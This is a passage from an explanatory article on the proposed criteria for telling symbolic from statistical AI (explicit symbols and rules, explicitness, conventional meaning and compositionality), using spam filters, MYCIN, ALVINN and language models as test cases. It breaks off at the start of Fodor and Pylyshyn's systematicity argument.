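# "Symbolic" versus "statistical" AI: the proposed criteria and why no precise definition has held

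## What do "symbolic" and "statistical" AI mean?

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) is the tradition of building systems from structured symbols, logic, rules and search. Statistical AI is the tradition of building systems whose behaviour comes from fitting a model, today usually a neural network, to data. Histories of AI often describe a contest between the two. Most people who have worked in AI could sort famous programs into the expected categories fairly easily, but would find it harder to say what criterion they were using. The usual proposals are explicit symbols and rules, the ability to build complex meanings out of parts, the ability to produce endlessly many new expressions, and reasoning about causes. Each of these criteria puts some systems in the wrong category.

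### One task done two ways

Spam filtering is simple enough to illustrate both approaches in full. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) ran two filters on the same 1,099 messages from Androutsopoulos's mailbox, 481 of which were spam.

One filter used the 58 keyword patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000. One of these patterns matches any message whose body contains ",000" and "!!" and "$". Presumably somebody noticed that get-rich-quick offers look like this and wrote the condition down. That is a rule: an instruction of the form "if this holds, do that", in terms that a person can read and apply to any message. The strings inside it are symbols. A symbol is a discrete, reusable token that stands for something and can combine with other tokens. The "$" is the same token wherever it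 turns up, it stands for dollars, and the word "and" joins it to other tokens to make a longer condition. (Rival definitions of a symbol exist, and the choice among them turns out to matter.)

For the other filter nobody wrote down what spam looks like. The researchers supplied messages that a person had already sorted, and a program counted how often each word appeared in the spam and in the legitimate mail. It kept the words that best told the two apart, as few as 50 in one of the best set-ups. To judge a new message, the filter combines the counts by Bayes' theorem:

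P(spam | message) ∝ P(spam) × P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) × …

Each factor on the right is a frequency from the training messages: the share of spam that contains the word or, if the new message lacks the word, the share of spam that lacks it too. The filter does the same calculation for legitimate mail and compares the two results. Statisticians call the method "naive" because multiplying the factors treats the words as independent within each category, which they are not. It still works surprisingly well. *A Plan for Spam* (2002), by the programmer Paul Graham, gives an example from Graham's own mail, where the word "sex" indicated spam with probability 0.97 and "sexy" with probability 0.99. With no other evidence, a message containing both words has a spam probability of (0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or about 0.9997.

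About 95% of what each filter blocked was spam, but the Outlook patterns caught only 53% of the spam, while the trained filter caught 84%. The comparison slightly favors the trained filter, because it had seen other mail from the same person and Outlook's patterns had to work for everybody. When Androutsopoulos and colleagues counted losing one legitimate message as 999 times worse than letting a spam message through, both filters did worse than no filter.

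Graham had spent about six months writing rules by hand before trying the counts. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam, with 1.2% false alarms, but each further gain was harder. The counts revealed clues that Graham had not thought of. The string "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

### Networks, weights and language models

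A neural network is much harder to read than a table of word frequencies, where anyone can look up "click" and see its number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* (2002) describes such networks as simplified models of the brain, made of many units (the counterparts of neurons) and weights that measure how strongly one unit connects to another. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with many examples.

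Hidden units, which sit between a neural network's input and output, let it do more than simple pattern-matching. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explains that a network without them has no internal representation and tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. Such a network cannot learn "one or the other but not both", because the two most dissimilar inputs, neither and both, need the same answer. The chapter sets out a way to train hidden units by passing the error backwards through the network to work out each weight's share of it. This method, now called backpropagation, is still the standard one.

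*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network's hidden units can represent things. In a local representation, the obvious scheme, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Ten on-off units can represent ten things locally, but they have 1,024 different patterns. If the patterns for "dog" and "cat" mostly overlap, much of what the network learns about dogs carries over to cats. The drawback is that individual units need not mean anything on their own, so one can't point to the token for "dog" as one can to the "$" in Outlook's pattern.

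A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. They then usually train it further, for instance to follow instructions. In *Language and Thought* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", after which a good prediction is "dog". To write a paragraph, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. High-performing models have billions of weights and learn from trillions of tokens.

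Rothschild argues that their success vindicates neural networks as a way of computing. It also shows the power of natural language, which is a symbolic system, because only the networks trained heavily on language have come to reason well across many subjects. If that is right, the same machines are evidence for both traditions, which suggests that the two labels may not be answers to the same question.

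### How the two traditions grew up

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), the philosopher John Haugeland said such work rested on the insight that computers can do more than arithmetic. They can manipulate symbol structures of any kind, whatever the symbols stand for, as long as the structures, the operations on them and the conditions for each operation are precisely specified. Formal logic already was symbol manipulation by explicit rules, and philosophers had tied logic to thinking since Aristotle, so it suddenly looked plausible that thinking in general worked this way. Newell and Simon later proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975) that a system that stores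 and transforms structures of symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

Symbolic AI reached its commercial high point with expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 450 rules and performed as well as some experts. XCON configured VAX computers for their manufacturer and cut a job of up to 90 days to about 90 minutes. But getting knowledge out of experts and into rules was slow, large rule sets were hard to maintain, and the programs failed badly outside their narrow fields.

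Haugeland coined the phrase "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" in 1985 for the attempt to get general, flexible intelligence by reasoning over a large store of facts. It was "old-fashioned" because its dominance had begun to wane and many younger researchers were turning to neural networks. Haugeland's favourite illustration of the problem with this approach was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 sentence, "The box was in the pen." A human translator sees that the pen must be a playpen, since a box will not fit inside a fountain pen. A program can store the sizes of boxes and of both kinds of pen, but it also needs a way to identify size as the relevant fact, and the number of combinations of facts to try explodes. If the preceding sentence is "They never found the microfilm," the pen may be a fountain pen after all. The phrase is narrower than "symbolic AI", which also includes systems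 such as Outlook's 58 patterns that nobody intended to produce general intelligence.

The 1986 volumes *Parallel Distributed Processing* introduced the rival movement, connectionism, which holds that networks of simple units with learned connection strengths are the best model of cognition. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton's chapter *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* opens with the question "What makes people smarter than machines?" People are not quicker or more precise, it says, but they are far better at recognising objects in a scene, understanding language and improving with practice. The classic answer from AI was that machines lacked the right software, whereas connectionists attributed the difference to the kind of machinery. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist who was a doctoral student at the time, recalls the excitement, the claims that symbolic AI had failed, and the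 doubts about whether the new models were intelligent in any deep sense. He heard all of it again in the debates of the early 2020s.

Much of the statistical work of the 1990s was not connectionist. Speech recognition used hidden Markov models, which assign probabilities to sequences of sounds and words, and text classification used methods like the spam filter's word counts. Neural networks became dominant after 2012, when graphics processors and very large datasets made it practical to train networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning. They were adopted first for image recognition, soon after for speech and translation, and then for language models. Rothschild remarks that the top AI systems at the turn of the century were mostly symbolic, and that the old debates continue in a field that now heavily favors statistical systems.

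The sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières measured this reversal in *Neurons spike back* (2018) by comparing citations to 106,278 connectionist publications and 65,522 symbolic ones. They classified the publications using two lists of technique names. The symbolic list included "expert system", "minimax", "Prolog" and "tree search", and the connectionist list included "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep neural network". This is a sensible way to chart a history, but it doesn't explain why a technique belongs on its list, and some work matches both. For example, the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion, is titled *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*.

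### A moving opposite

"Symbolic" is hard to define partly because the term it is contrasted with has changed. In the 1980s the opposite was "connectionist", and connectionists also called their approach "subsymbolic", meaning that it operates below the level of meaningful tokens. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) contrasted logical rules, which give a rigid yes or no, with probabilities, which give a degree of confidence. Androutsopoulos and colleagues contrasted hand-written patterns with a filter that learns.

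These contrasts do not divide systems in the same way. The trained spam filter is probabilistic and learned, but its working parts are whole English words, so it is a poor example of a subsymbolic system. Sahami and colleagues mention earlier programs that learned rules for sorting email, so a system can be both learned and rule-based. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, grouped three oppositions together in one title, *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). But "neat" and "scruffy" were originally names for two styles of symbolic research, one built on logic and the other on whatever worked. Goel thinks both main labels are misleading. On Goel's account, the symbolic school cares about knowledge and its use in reasoning, and symbols are only how it has tended to write knowledge down, while the connectionist school cares about learning associations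 from data with little prior knowledge. That may well describe what each side values, but whether it also sorts the systems they built needs to be tested.

### When does a criterion separate the two?

A feature distinguishes symbolic from statistical AI only if every system that people call symbolic has it and no system that people call statistical does. One symbolic system without the feature is enough to show that it isn't necessary for being symbolic, and one statistical system with the feature is enough to show that it isn't sufficient. Many arguments about AI check for only one of these counterexamples.

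The spam filters and MYCIN show how proposed criteria fail. "Works on discrete words" describes Outlook's patterns, but it also describes the trained filter, so the feature is not sufficient to make a system symbolic. "Gives a flat yes or no" also fits Outlook's patterns, but it is not a necessary feature, because MYCIN, a standard example of symbolic AI, attached a numerical degree of certainty to its conclusions. "Contains knowledge that a person put in by hand" fits the trained filter too, at least in the version that gave Sahami and colleagues their best result. They added about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other hints, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu". With these additions, the share of blocked messages that really were junk rose from 97.1% to 100%, and the share of junk caught rose from 94.3% to 98.3%. Many of the phrases came from an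 existing set of hand-written rules.

The test depends on how people already use the two words, so a criterion should be judged mainly on the clear cases: the Logic Theorist, MYCIN and XCON are symbolic, while trained networks and word-count filters are statistical. A criterion can leave AlphaGo unclassified, since everyone regards it as a mixture, but misclassifying MYCIN is a serious fault. The standard also has to be the same for both traditions. A programmer can write a Bayesian spam filter in Prolog, a language built for logic, and an engineer can set a network's weights by hand so that it computes "and" and "or". If a feature counts as present in symbolic systems because someone could build it in, the same rule has to apply to networks.

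## Do symbols and explicit rules mark the boundary?

The most obvious, literal definition of symbolic AI is ambiguous. Under this definition, a symbolic system manipulates discrete tokens by explicit rules, and a statistical system does something else. Outlook's spam patterns, the Logic Theorist and MYCIN all count as symbolic, but people interpret "token" and "explicit rule" in more than one way. A broad interpretation includes every program on every digital computer, while a strict one excludes some programs that everybody calls symbolic.

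### What Newell and Simon meant

The most influential definition is the "physical symbol system" that Newell and Simon described in their 1975 lecture, published in 1976. Its symbols are physical patterns, such as marks on paper or charges in a memory chip. Tokens of these symbols form expressions when they are physically related, for instance by being side by side. "p or q" is an expression made of three symbols. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so it produces a collection of expressions that changes over time.

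Designation and interpretation connect the expressions to the world and to the machine's behaviour. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, a file name designates a file because a program that has the name can open the file and act on its contents. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

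Newell and Simon also required that a symbol be able to designate any expression, and that there be expressions for every process the machine can carry out. The machine must be able to create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions must last until something alters them, and the machine must be able to hold an essentially unlimited number of them. Together these requirements describe a universal computer, one that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

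Newell and Simon thought this kind of system was necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, a claim known as the physical symbol system hypothesis. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, human or machine, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that someone could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They presented this as an empirical claim and compared it to the germ theory of disease. Evidence could count against it, at least if "symbol" does not cover everything.

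In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew up a stricter list. A symbol system, on Harnad's account, meets eight conditions:

1. It has a set of arbitrary physical tokens.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the tokens' shapes, never to their meanings.
5. What the rules do is combine and recombine tokens.
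6. Some tokens are atomic, with no smaller tokens inside them.
7. Others are composite strings.
8. The whole system, including its rules, has a systematic interpretation.

Harnad (1994) explains in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* that a symbol is "arbitrary" when its shape has no connection with what people can interpret it as meaning. The word "dog", for example, does not look like a dog. Harnad thought that all eight conditions mattered and used a thermostat to show why. A thermostat behaves as if it were following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no such rule, so it only acts in accordance with one. MYCIN does follow rules, because its rules are expressions that another part of the program reads.

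### Why every computer program passes

Suppose a neural network multiplies an input of 0.5 by a weight of 0.8. On a digital computer, each number is a string of bits. A circuit turns the two strings into a third by following the rules of binary arithmetic, which depend only on the pattern of ones and zeros. The program that specifies what to multiply is also a string of bits. The bits are atomic symbols, the numbers are composites of them, and the whole system can be systematically interpreted as arithmetic. A neural network simulated on a digital computer therefore meets all eight of Harnad's conditions for a symbol system, as does a weather-forecasting program.

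The bits in the network seem to be the wrong kind of token, because they stand for numbers like 0.8, whereas MYCIN's tokens stand for bacteria and blood cultures. But excluding them for that reason adds a condition about what tokens stand for, which neither definition contains. The condition also wouldn't exclude the trained spam filter, whose tokens are English words.

Language models make the problem worse. Most of the tokens they read and write meet the ordinary definition of a symbol. A model that works through a problem in steps writes an expression, reads it back and writes another, which is close to Newell and Simon's machine with its changing collection of expressions. With tools, the model also has designation, because it can use a file name to get at a file, and interpretation, because it can write a program and run it. It still differs from MYCIN in how it gets from one token to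 the next, since it does arithmetic with billions of weights while MYCIN looks up a rule about infections. A definition that requires only tokens doesn't include this difference.

Some of the confusion is purely verbal. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) relays a warning from the AI researcher Luc Steels that "symbol" has different meanings in computer science and the study of language. Steels wanted to separate the debate about symbols in intelligence from the question of whether a program is written in a symbolic programming language. A Bayesian spam filter written in Prolog is full of symbols in the computer scientist's sense, but it still recognises spam by calculating probabilities.

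### The quarrel over a driving network

In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers in a loose movement called "situated action" argued that much intelligent behaviour is a direct response to the surroundings, with little or no use of plans or symbols. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action* (1993) that the movement's own systems were symbolic. They counted a pattern as a symbol if the system could tell whether it was the same as other patterns and if it could "designate or denote" something. They left out the requirement that a symbol system be able to build and alter arbitrary expressions.

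Vera and Simon's examples included Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which wandered around offices without a central map. The lowest layer of control adds the sonar readings into a single repulsive force. One simple mechanism checks whether the force passes a threshold, and another turns the robot away. Vera and Simon called the robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" on the grounds that sensory information becomes symbols, which lead to motor symbols.

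Vera and Simon also discussed Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin. Pengi keeps track of entities such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me", which may be a different bee from one moment to the next. Agre and Chapman denied that this was a symbol in the traditional sense, because it has no fixed object. Vera and Simon replied with the good point that "this" and "she" would then not be symbols either. But they went further and argued that even in a wired-in reflex, the nerve impulse denotes whatever set it off, so there is every reason to regard it as a symbol.

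The most troublesome case was Navlab, a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In one configuration, a neural network called ALVINN steered the vehicle. It had learned by matching video of the road ahead to a human driver's actions. ALVINN could follow a road well but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a separate navigator with a map handled such decisions. Navlab's developers described the networks as reactive and said they needed "a source of symbolic knowledge" to carry out a mission. Vera and Simon classed the whole vehicle as symbolic. In a footnote, they said they believed the network was symbolic too but would not discuss the issue there.

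Dean Pomerleau, who had built ALVINN, was among those who objected. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) accused Vera and Simon of forcing the network into "their already bulging symbolist tent" and stretching the hypothesis too far. They argued that if any signal is a symbol, both halves of the hypothesis become trivially true, and no discovery about brains or machines could count against it. Sufficiency follows because physical symbol systems are universal computers, unless one thinks that the mind is something beyond physics. Necessity follows because every intelligent animal has nerves that carry signals.

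Other critics made similar complaints. Agre, quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, wrote that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right." Clancey (1993), in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, was willing to apply the word to smoke signals and neural maps, but thought a science of symbols had to tell them apart. Vera and Simon partly conceded the point when they described condition-action rules as "an essentially neutral language" for linking information to action. If the language is neutral, being able to describe ALVINN in it is not evidence of what kind of system ALVINN is.

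Touretzky and Pomerleau agreed that symbols must designate something, but they also required "combinatorial power". In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, the philosopher István Berkeley describes a small neural network that learned to judge simple logical arguments. The activity of one of its hidden units averaged 0.03 when the argument's main connective was "or", 0.11 when it was "if … then" and 0.82 when it was "not both … and". Each level denotes a connective, so it is a symbol by Vera and Simon's definition but only a representation by Touretzky and Pomerleau's. Berkeley doesn't choose between the definitions, but points out that there is a case for calling neural networks symbolic if one accepts Vera and Simon's broader definition.

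The added condition is an improvement. *The Hearts of Symbols* (Touretzky, 1993) uses it to exclude a network that has learned to output 1 when one shape is above another, because that network is a detector whose output doesn't combine with anything. But the condition doesn't put all neural networks on one side of the boundary. Touretzky thought that a network could have symbols of its own, each a cluster of points in a continuous space, and that these might change with context in a way that the tokens in an ordinary program do not. A definition can't settle whether a particular trained network has such symbols.

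Another option is to apply Newell and Simon's full list of requirements. LibreTexts reports that Wells did this in 1996, objecting that Brooks's robots are not universal computers and so can't be physical symbol systems. Requiring universality excludes the robots, but it also excludes Outlook's patterns, which can compute very little. It may also exclude MYCIN, if MYCIN is considered as a program for diagnosing infections, although Lisp, the language its developers wrote it in, is universal.

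### Rules that nobody wrote down

If requiring tokens counts too many systems as symbolic, also requiring explicit rules might exclude some of them. Harnad's conditions require rules that are themselves strings of tokens, and nobody can find a line in ALVINN that reads "steer left when the road bends left".

Some of the best-known defenders of the symbolic view reject this criterion. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argue that "classical" systems, their name for symbolic ones, don't need explicit rules. Some of what a computer does has to be wired in, since otherwise it would need instructions for following its instructions, and so on without end. An engineer can even wire in the entire program, provided that the machine never needs to inspect or change it. Fodor and Pylyshyn do require the data to be explicit. A program that analyses English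 sentences needs explicit descriptions of their structure, but its grammar can be wired in.

Compiling a grammar can remove its explicit rules without changing how a program analyses sentences. A programmer can store the grammar as a table of rules that a general-purpose parser looks up, or compile it into machine code, which may have no separate piece corresponding to a given rule. If being symbolic required explicit rules, compiling the grammar would turn a symbolic system into a non-symbolic one, a conclusion that probably no one wants to accept.

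Explicit rules aren't sufficient either, because neural networks can have them. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, cites a network built to run a production system, a set of if-then rules that act on a working memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought that connectionist systems could not have explicit rules, could reply that such a network merely implements a classical system. That may be a fair description, but if every network with explicit rules counts as classical, then connectionist networks lack them by definition.

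Language models are a more familiar example. Developers routinely give them written instructions, which the models process as tokens and usually follow. MYCIN's rule interpreter could not skip the conditions of a rule it had called up, whereas a language model can miss an instruction. This is an important difference in reliability, but the rules are equally explicit in both systems.

### When is information explicit?

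All this assumes that the meaning of "explicit" is clear, but the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that it isn't. In one of Kirsh's examples, "∛125" and "5" express the same number, but only "5" gives it explicitly, because "∛125" has to be worked out. Kirsh thought that defining explicit information as what anyone can see on the page puts too much weight on appearance and too little on the system that has to use the information.

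Kirsh proposed, roughly, that for information to be explicit, the items carrying it must be easy to separate and identify, and the system must be able to read them in a fixed time, however much else it stores. A printed telephone directory shows why the user matters. A reader can find Maria Lopez's number quickly but may have to go through the whole book to find out whose number ends in 0142, although the printed text is the same in both cases.

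On this account, explicit information is not unique to either tradition. The Logic Theorist's axioms were explicit, but a theorem that follows from them was not, because the program might need a long search to find the proof and so fail Kirsh's test on speed. ALVINN was fast enough, since it could produce a steering direction in a single pass through the network, but it failed the test on separability because the information was spread over weights that also carried information about every other kind of road. Explicitness therefore seems to be a matter of degree on more than one scale, and is unlikely to provide a sharp boundary between two kinds of AI.

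### Symbols for somebody

The definitions so far depend on whether there are symbols inside the machine. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that nothing is a symbol in itself. They take this from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished symbols from signs that resemble what they stand for, like a portrait, or have a physical connection with it, as smoke has with fire. A symbol, such as a national flag, has its meaning only because its users agree on it. A symbol therefore needs an interpreter, and the useful question is how well a person or machine handles meanings set by convention.

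They describe this ability as receptive (picking up existing conventions), constructive (inventing new ones), embedded (treating each symbol as part of a wider system), malleable (changing a meaning when there is reason to), meaningful (understanding the reasons for a piece of reasoning as well as its steps) and graded, since all of these come in degrees. The language models of 2021 were mostly receptive. They could use a made-up verb correctly after reading its definition, but there was little evidence that they would coin a term to help them reach a goal. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, did poorly on "meaningful" because of its search, the most traditionally symbolic part of the system. Its designers had built the search as a fixed, rule-based procedure, so AlphaZero could not explain why a line of reasoning was a good one.

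The definitions disagree even about simple cases:

| Definition of a symbol | Words in MYCIN's rules | Activity in ALVINN | Words a language model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designates something (Vera and Simon) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designates something and has combinatorial power (Touretzky and Pomerleau) | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Has a meaning by convention for an interpreter (Santoro and colleagues) | For the doctors, hardly for MYCIN | Only for a researcher who assigns one | For readers, and to some degree for the model |

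The criterion in the bottom row explains why inspecting a bit pattern never reveals whether it is a symbol, and it replaces an argument about definitions with abilities that researchers can test. But as a way to sort the two traditions, it gets the clear cases backwards. MYCIN could not invent a convention, alter one or explain why its rules made sense, so by this standard it is barely symbolic, while a modern language model is much more symbolic.

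Under this definition, symbols also don't have to be discrete. People interpret continuous changes in pitch and volume as sarcasm, and Santoro and colleagues conclude that "any substrate can be symbolic to a fluent symbol user". This includes the continuous vectors in a neural network, which many people regard as the opposite of symbols. The definition also makes symbols much less useful for explaining intelligent behaviour. Newell and Simon wanted to explain that behaviour by the symbols inside a system, but if having symbols means behaving in certain intelligent ways, it can't also be the cause of that behaviour.

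Andrew Lampinen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, still holds the view. Lampinen wrote *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) after a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. Lampinen argues there that formal symbol systems are external tools for mathematicians and language models alike, and that the intelligence lies in the intuition that guides their use. Lampinen needs a word for the equations, programs and proof checkers that serve as the tools, and uses "symbols" in the classical sense, with a footnote saying that symbols are really subjective and graded.

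## Does compositionality mark the boundary?

Touretzky and Pomerleau insisted that a symbol has to combine with other symbols as well as designate something. That suggests another way to divide the two traditions. On this criterion, symbolic systems build complex meanings out of simple ones, while statistical systems learn each pattern whole. The first ability is called compositionality. In a compositional language, the meanings of the parts and the way they fit together determine the meaning of the whole.

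Linguists and logicians define compositionality exactly, but their definition excludes surprisingly little. Arguments about AI mostly rely on the related idea of systematicity, meaning that a system that can process one combination ("dogs chase cats") can also process its rearrangements ("cats chase dogs").

### One equation

Suppose a rule of grammar F joins two expressions, a and b, into a longer one, and write m(a) for the meaning of a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the standard definition, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague. A language is compositional if every rule F has a matching operation G on meanings, such that

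m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

for all the expressions that F can join. G can use what a and b mean, but nothing else about them, such as their spelling or length.

In "black dog", F puts an adjective in front of a noun. If "black" means the set of black things and "dog" means the set of dogs, G takes the overlap of the two sets. The same G works for "white cat" but not for "fake gun", because nothing is both a fake gun and a gun. A linguist can fix this by treating the meaning of every adjective as a function from one set to another, so that "fake" turns the set of guns into the set of things made to look like guns. G then applies the adjective's function to the noun's set. The definition allows both treatments because it doesn't restrict what meanings can be.

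Arithmetic is tidier. If an expression means the number it stands for, the rule for "+" has addition as its G and the rule for "×" has multiplication:

m("(2 + 3) × 4") = m("2 + 3") × m("4") = (m("2") + m("3")) × m("4") = 20

Replacing "2 + 3" with "6 − 1" leaves the answer alone, because multiplication receives a 5 either way.

Zadrozny's *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994) compares two grammars for numerals. One splits off the last digit, so "507" consists of "50" and "7", and the function G(x, y) = 10x + y computes the numeral's value from the values of its parts. The other splits off the first digit, so "507" consists of "5" and "07", and no function G can work. "7" and "07" both mean seven, but putting a "5" in front produces fifty-seven in one case and five hundred and seven in the other, so G would have to give two different results for the same two numbers. Since the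 numerals and their values are the same under both grammars, whether a language is compositional depends on the grammar used to analyse it.

### Why almost anything passes

The second grammar failed because two synonyms were not interchangeable, and this is the only way a grammar can fail. Pagin and Westerståhl prove this in *Compositionality I* (2010), using a framework that the logician Wilfrid Hodges developed. They show that if the parts of meaningful expressions are themselves meaningful, G exists exactly when swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole. If G exists, synonyms give it the same input and so the same output. Conversely, if swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, G can be constructed. Its output for any two meanings is the meaning of the expression formed by joining expressions that have them. It doesn't matter which expressions are chosen,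 because the alternatives are synonyms.

A G built in this way may be just an endless table of special cases. Worse, a language without synonyms automatically counts as compositional, because it has no synonyms to swap. For example, a code book could give each of 10,000 phrases a random meaning, never using the same meaning twice. This code would be compositional, even though knowing what "red" and "door" mean in it would not help a reader work out what "red door" means.

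Neural networks can pass just as easily. Suppose the "meaning" of a phrase is the pattern of activity it produces in a network. The pattern is a long list of numbers, and two phrases will almost never produce exactly the same list. The network then has no synonyms, so it is compositional whatever it has learned, and it probably was even before training.

Statistical systems can also meet the definition without any trickery. Graham's formula calculated the spam probability of a pair of words from the probabilities of the two words alone, as the definition requires of G. Such a filter gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same score. Pagin and Westerståhl quote John Buridan, who made a similar mistake about language in the fourteenth century. He held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. His theory is compositional even though it is wrong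 about Latin and English, since it implies that "All A's are B's" means the same as "All B's are A's".

Zadrozny went further and showed how to make any language pass, including one with troublesome synonyms. One of the examples is the idiom "high seas". A high wall extends upwards, whereas the high seas are merely open, so the usual meaning of "high" seems not to contribute. Zadrozny replaces the meaning of each expression with a table. The table for "high" has one entry for its old meaning, one that pairs "wall" with the meaning of "high wall", and one that pairs "seas" with the meaning of "high seas". To understand a phrase, look up the second word in the first word's table. Writing s.t for s followed by t, and μ for the new meanings, the construction guarantees that

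μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation is compositionality, with table lookup as the function G. Under the second, each expression's old meaning is still in its table, listed under the expression's own name. Some of these tables have to contain themselves, so the proof uses a version of set theory that permits this. Zadrozny concluded that the standard definition is "formally vacuous".

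The obvious objection is that the new "meanings" are not meanings in the ordinary sense. As the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, someone could learn all of them without knowing what a single expression means. Other critics objected that the construction gives synonyms different meanings, as it would have to for "7" and "07" under the grammar that splits off the first digit. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000), answer that any compositional scheme must give different meanings to expressions that aren't interchangeable, and that linguists already routinely replace simple meanings with functions.

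The critics have a good case where there is independent evidence of what words mean, as there is for English. When the meanings are fixed in advance, the equation can fail, so it is a substantive claim. But people want to use the criterion to classify AI, and nobody has fixed in advance what the states of a neural network mean.

Zadrozny's remedy was to restrict G. If G has to be a polynomial, such as 10x + y, the grammar that splits off the last digit passes, while the one that splits off the first digit fails and no table can make it pass. This is closer to what people mean when they call language compositional, which is that a few simple operations apply everywhere. But "few" and "simple" are matters of degree, and neural networks constantly perform addition and multiplication, which are among the simplest operations.

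Some notations that nobody would call statistical also fit the definition poorly. In chess notation, "Nb5" means that a knight moves to the square b5, but not which knight or from where. Readers work that out by following the game from the start, so the parts of "Nb5" do not determine the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the notation still counts as compositional if we take "Nb5" to mean only "some knight moves from somewhere to b5". That may be right, but chess notation plainly combines discrete tokens by rules, so it should meet the definition without being reinterpreted.

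### Keeping the parts or recovering them

A stricter criterion concerns how a system stores a complex expression. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways of doing this. The first is "concatenative": the complex expression literally contains its parts, as "P&Q" contains "P" and "Q". The second is merely "functional": the parts need not be present, as long as there are general and reliable procedures for building the whole from the parts and recovering the parts from the whole.

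Van Gelder illustrates the second with a numbering scheme that the logician Kurt Gödel invented. Give the sign for "not" the number 3 and the sentence P the number 5. To encode "not P", use the two numbers as powers of the first two primes:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Factoring 1944 into 2³ × 3⁵ recovers the 3 and the 5, in order, but neither digit appears in the numeral. Van Gelder notes that every printed 5 has a flat top and that no part of "1944" does.

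Van Gelder thought this was the real difference between the traditions. Newell and Simon's expressions physically contain their symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise held that in a classical machine the token for "A&B" has the token for "A" as a part. Connectionists were building representations without such parts. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack had trained a network to compress a sequence into a single pattern over its hidden units and then recover the items in order. Nothing in the pattern looked like a token of any item in the sequence.

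This distinction is much more useful than simply equating symbolic AI with compositionality, but it still misclassifies some systems. If a programmer compresses MYCIN's rules to save disk space, the compressed file need not contain the word "infection", and the program has to unpack a rule before using it, but MYCIN is hardly less symbolic as a result. Conversely, the text that a language model reads and writes is fully concatenative, because the sentence "dogs chase cats" contains the word "dogs". The model turns the words into patterns of numbers for its internal work, where the parts may be recoverable without being present, but it turns the result back into words before each new step.

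Van Gelder considered the objection that storage is only an implementation detail. He replied that accepting it would mean giving up the classical explanation of thinking, because symbols that are not physically present can't cause the system's behaviour. This is a fair reply for a theory of the mind, but if the same criterion is used to classify programs, a change in file format could change whether a program counts as symbolic or statistical.

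### The systematicity argument

The best-known argument that networks lack something symbolic systems have comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. It concerns human thought, but people have applied it to AI ever since. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. This is too regular to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
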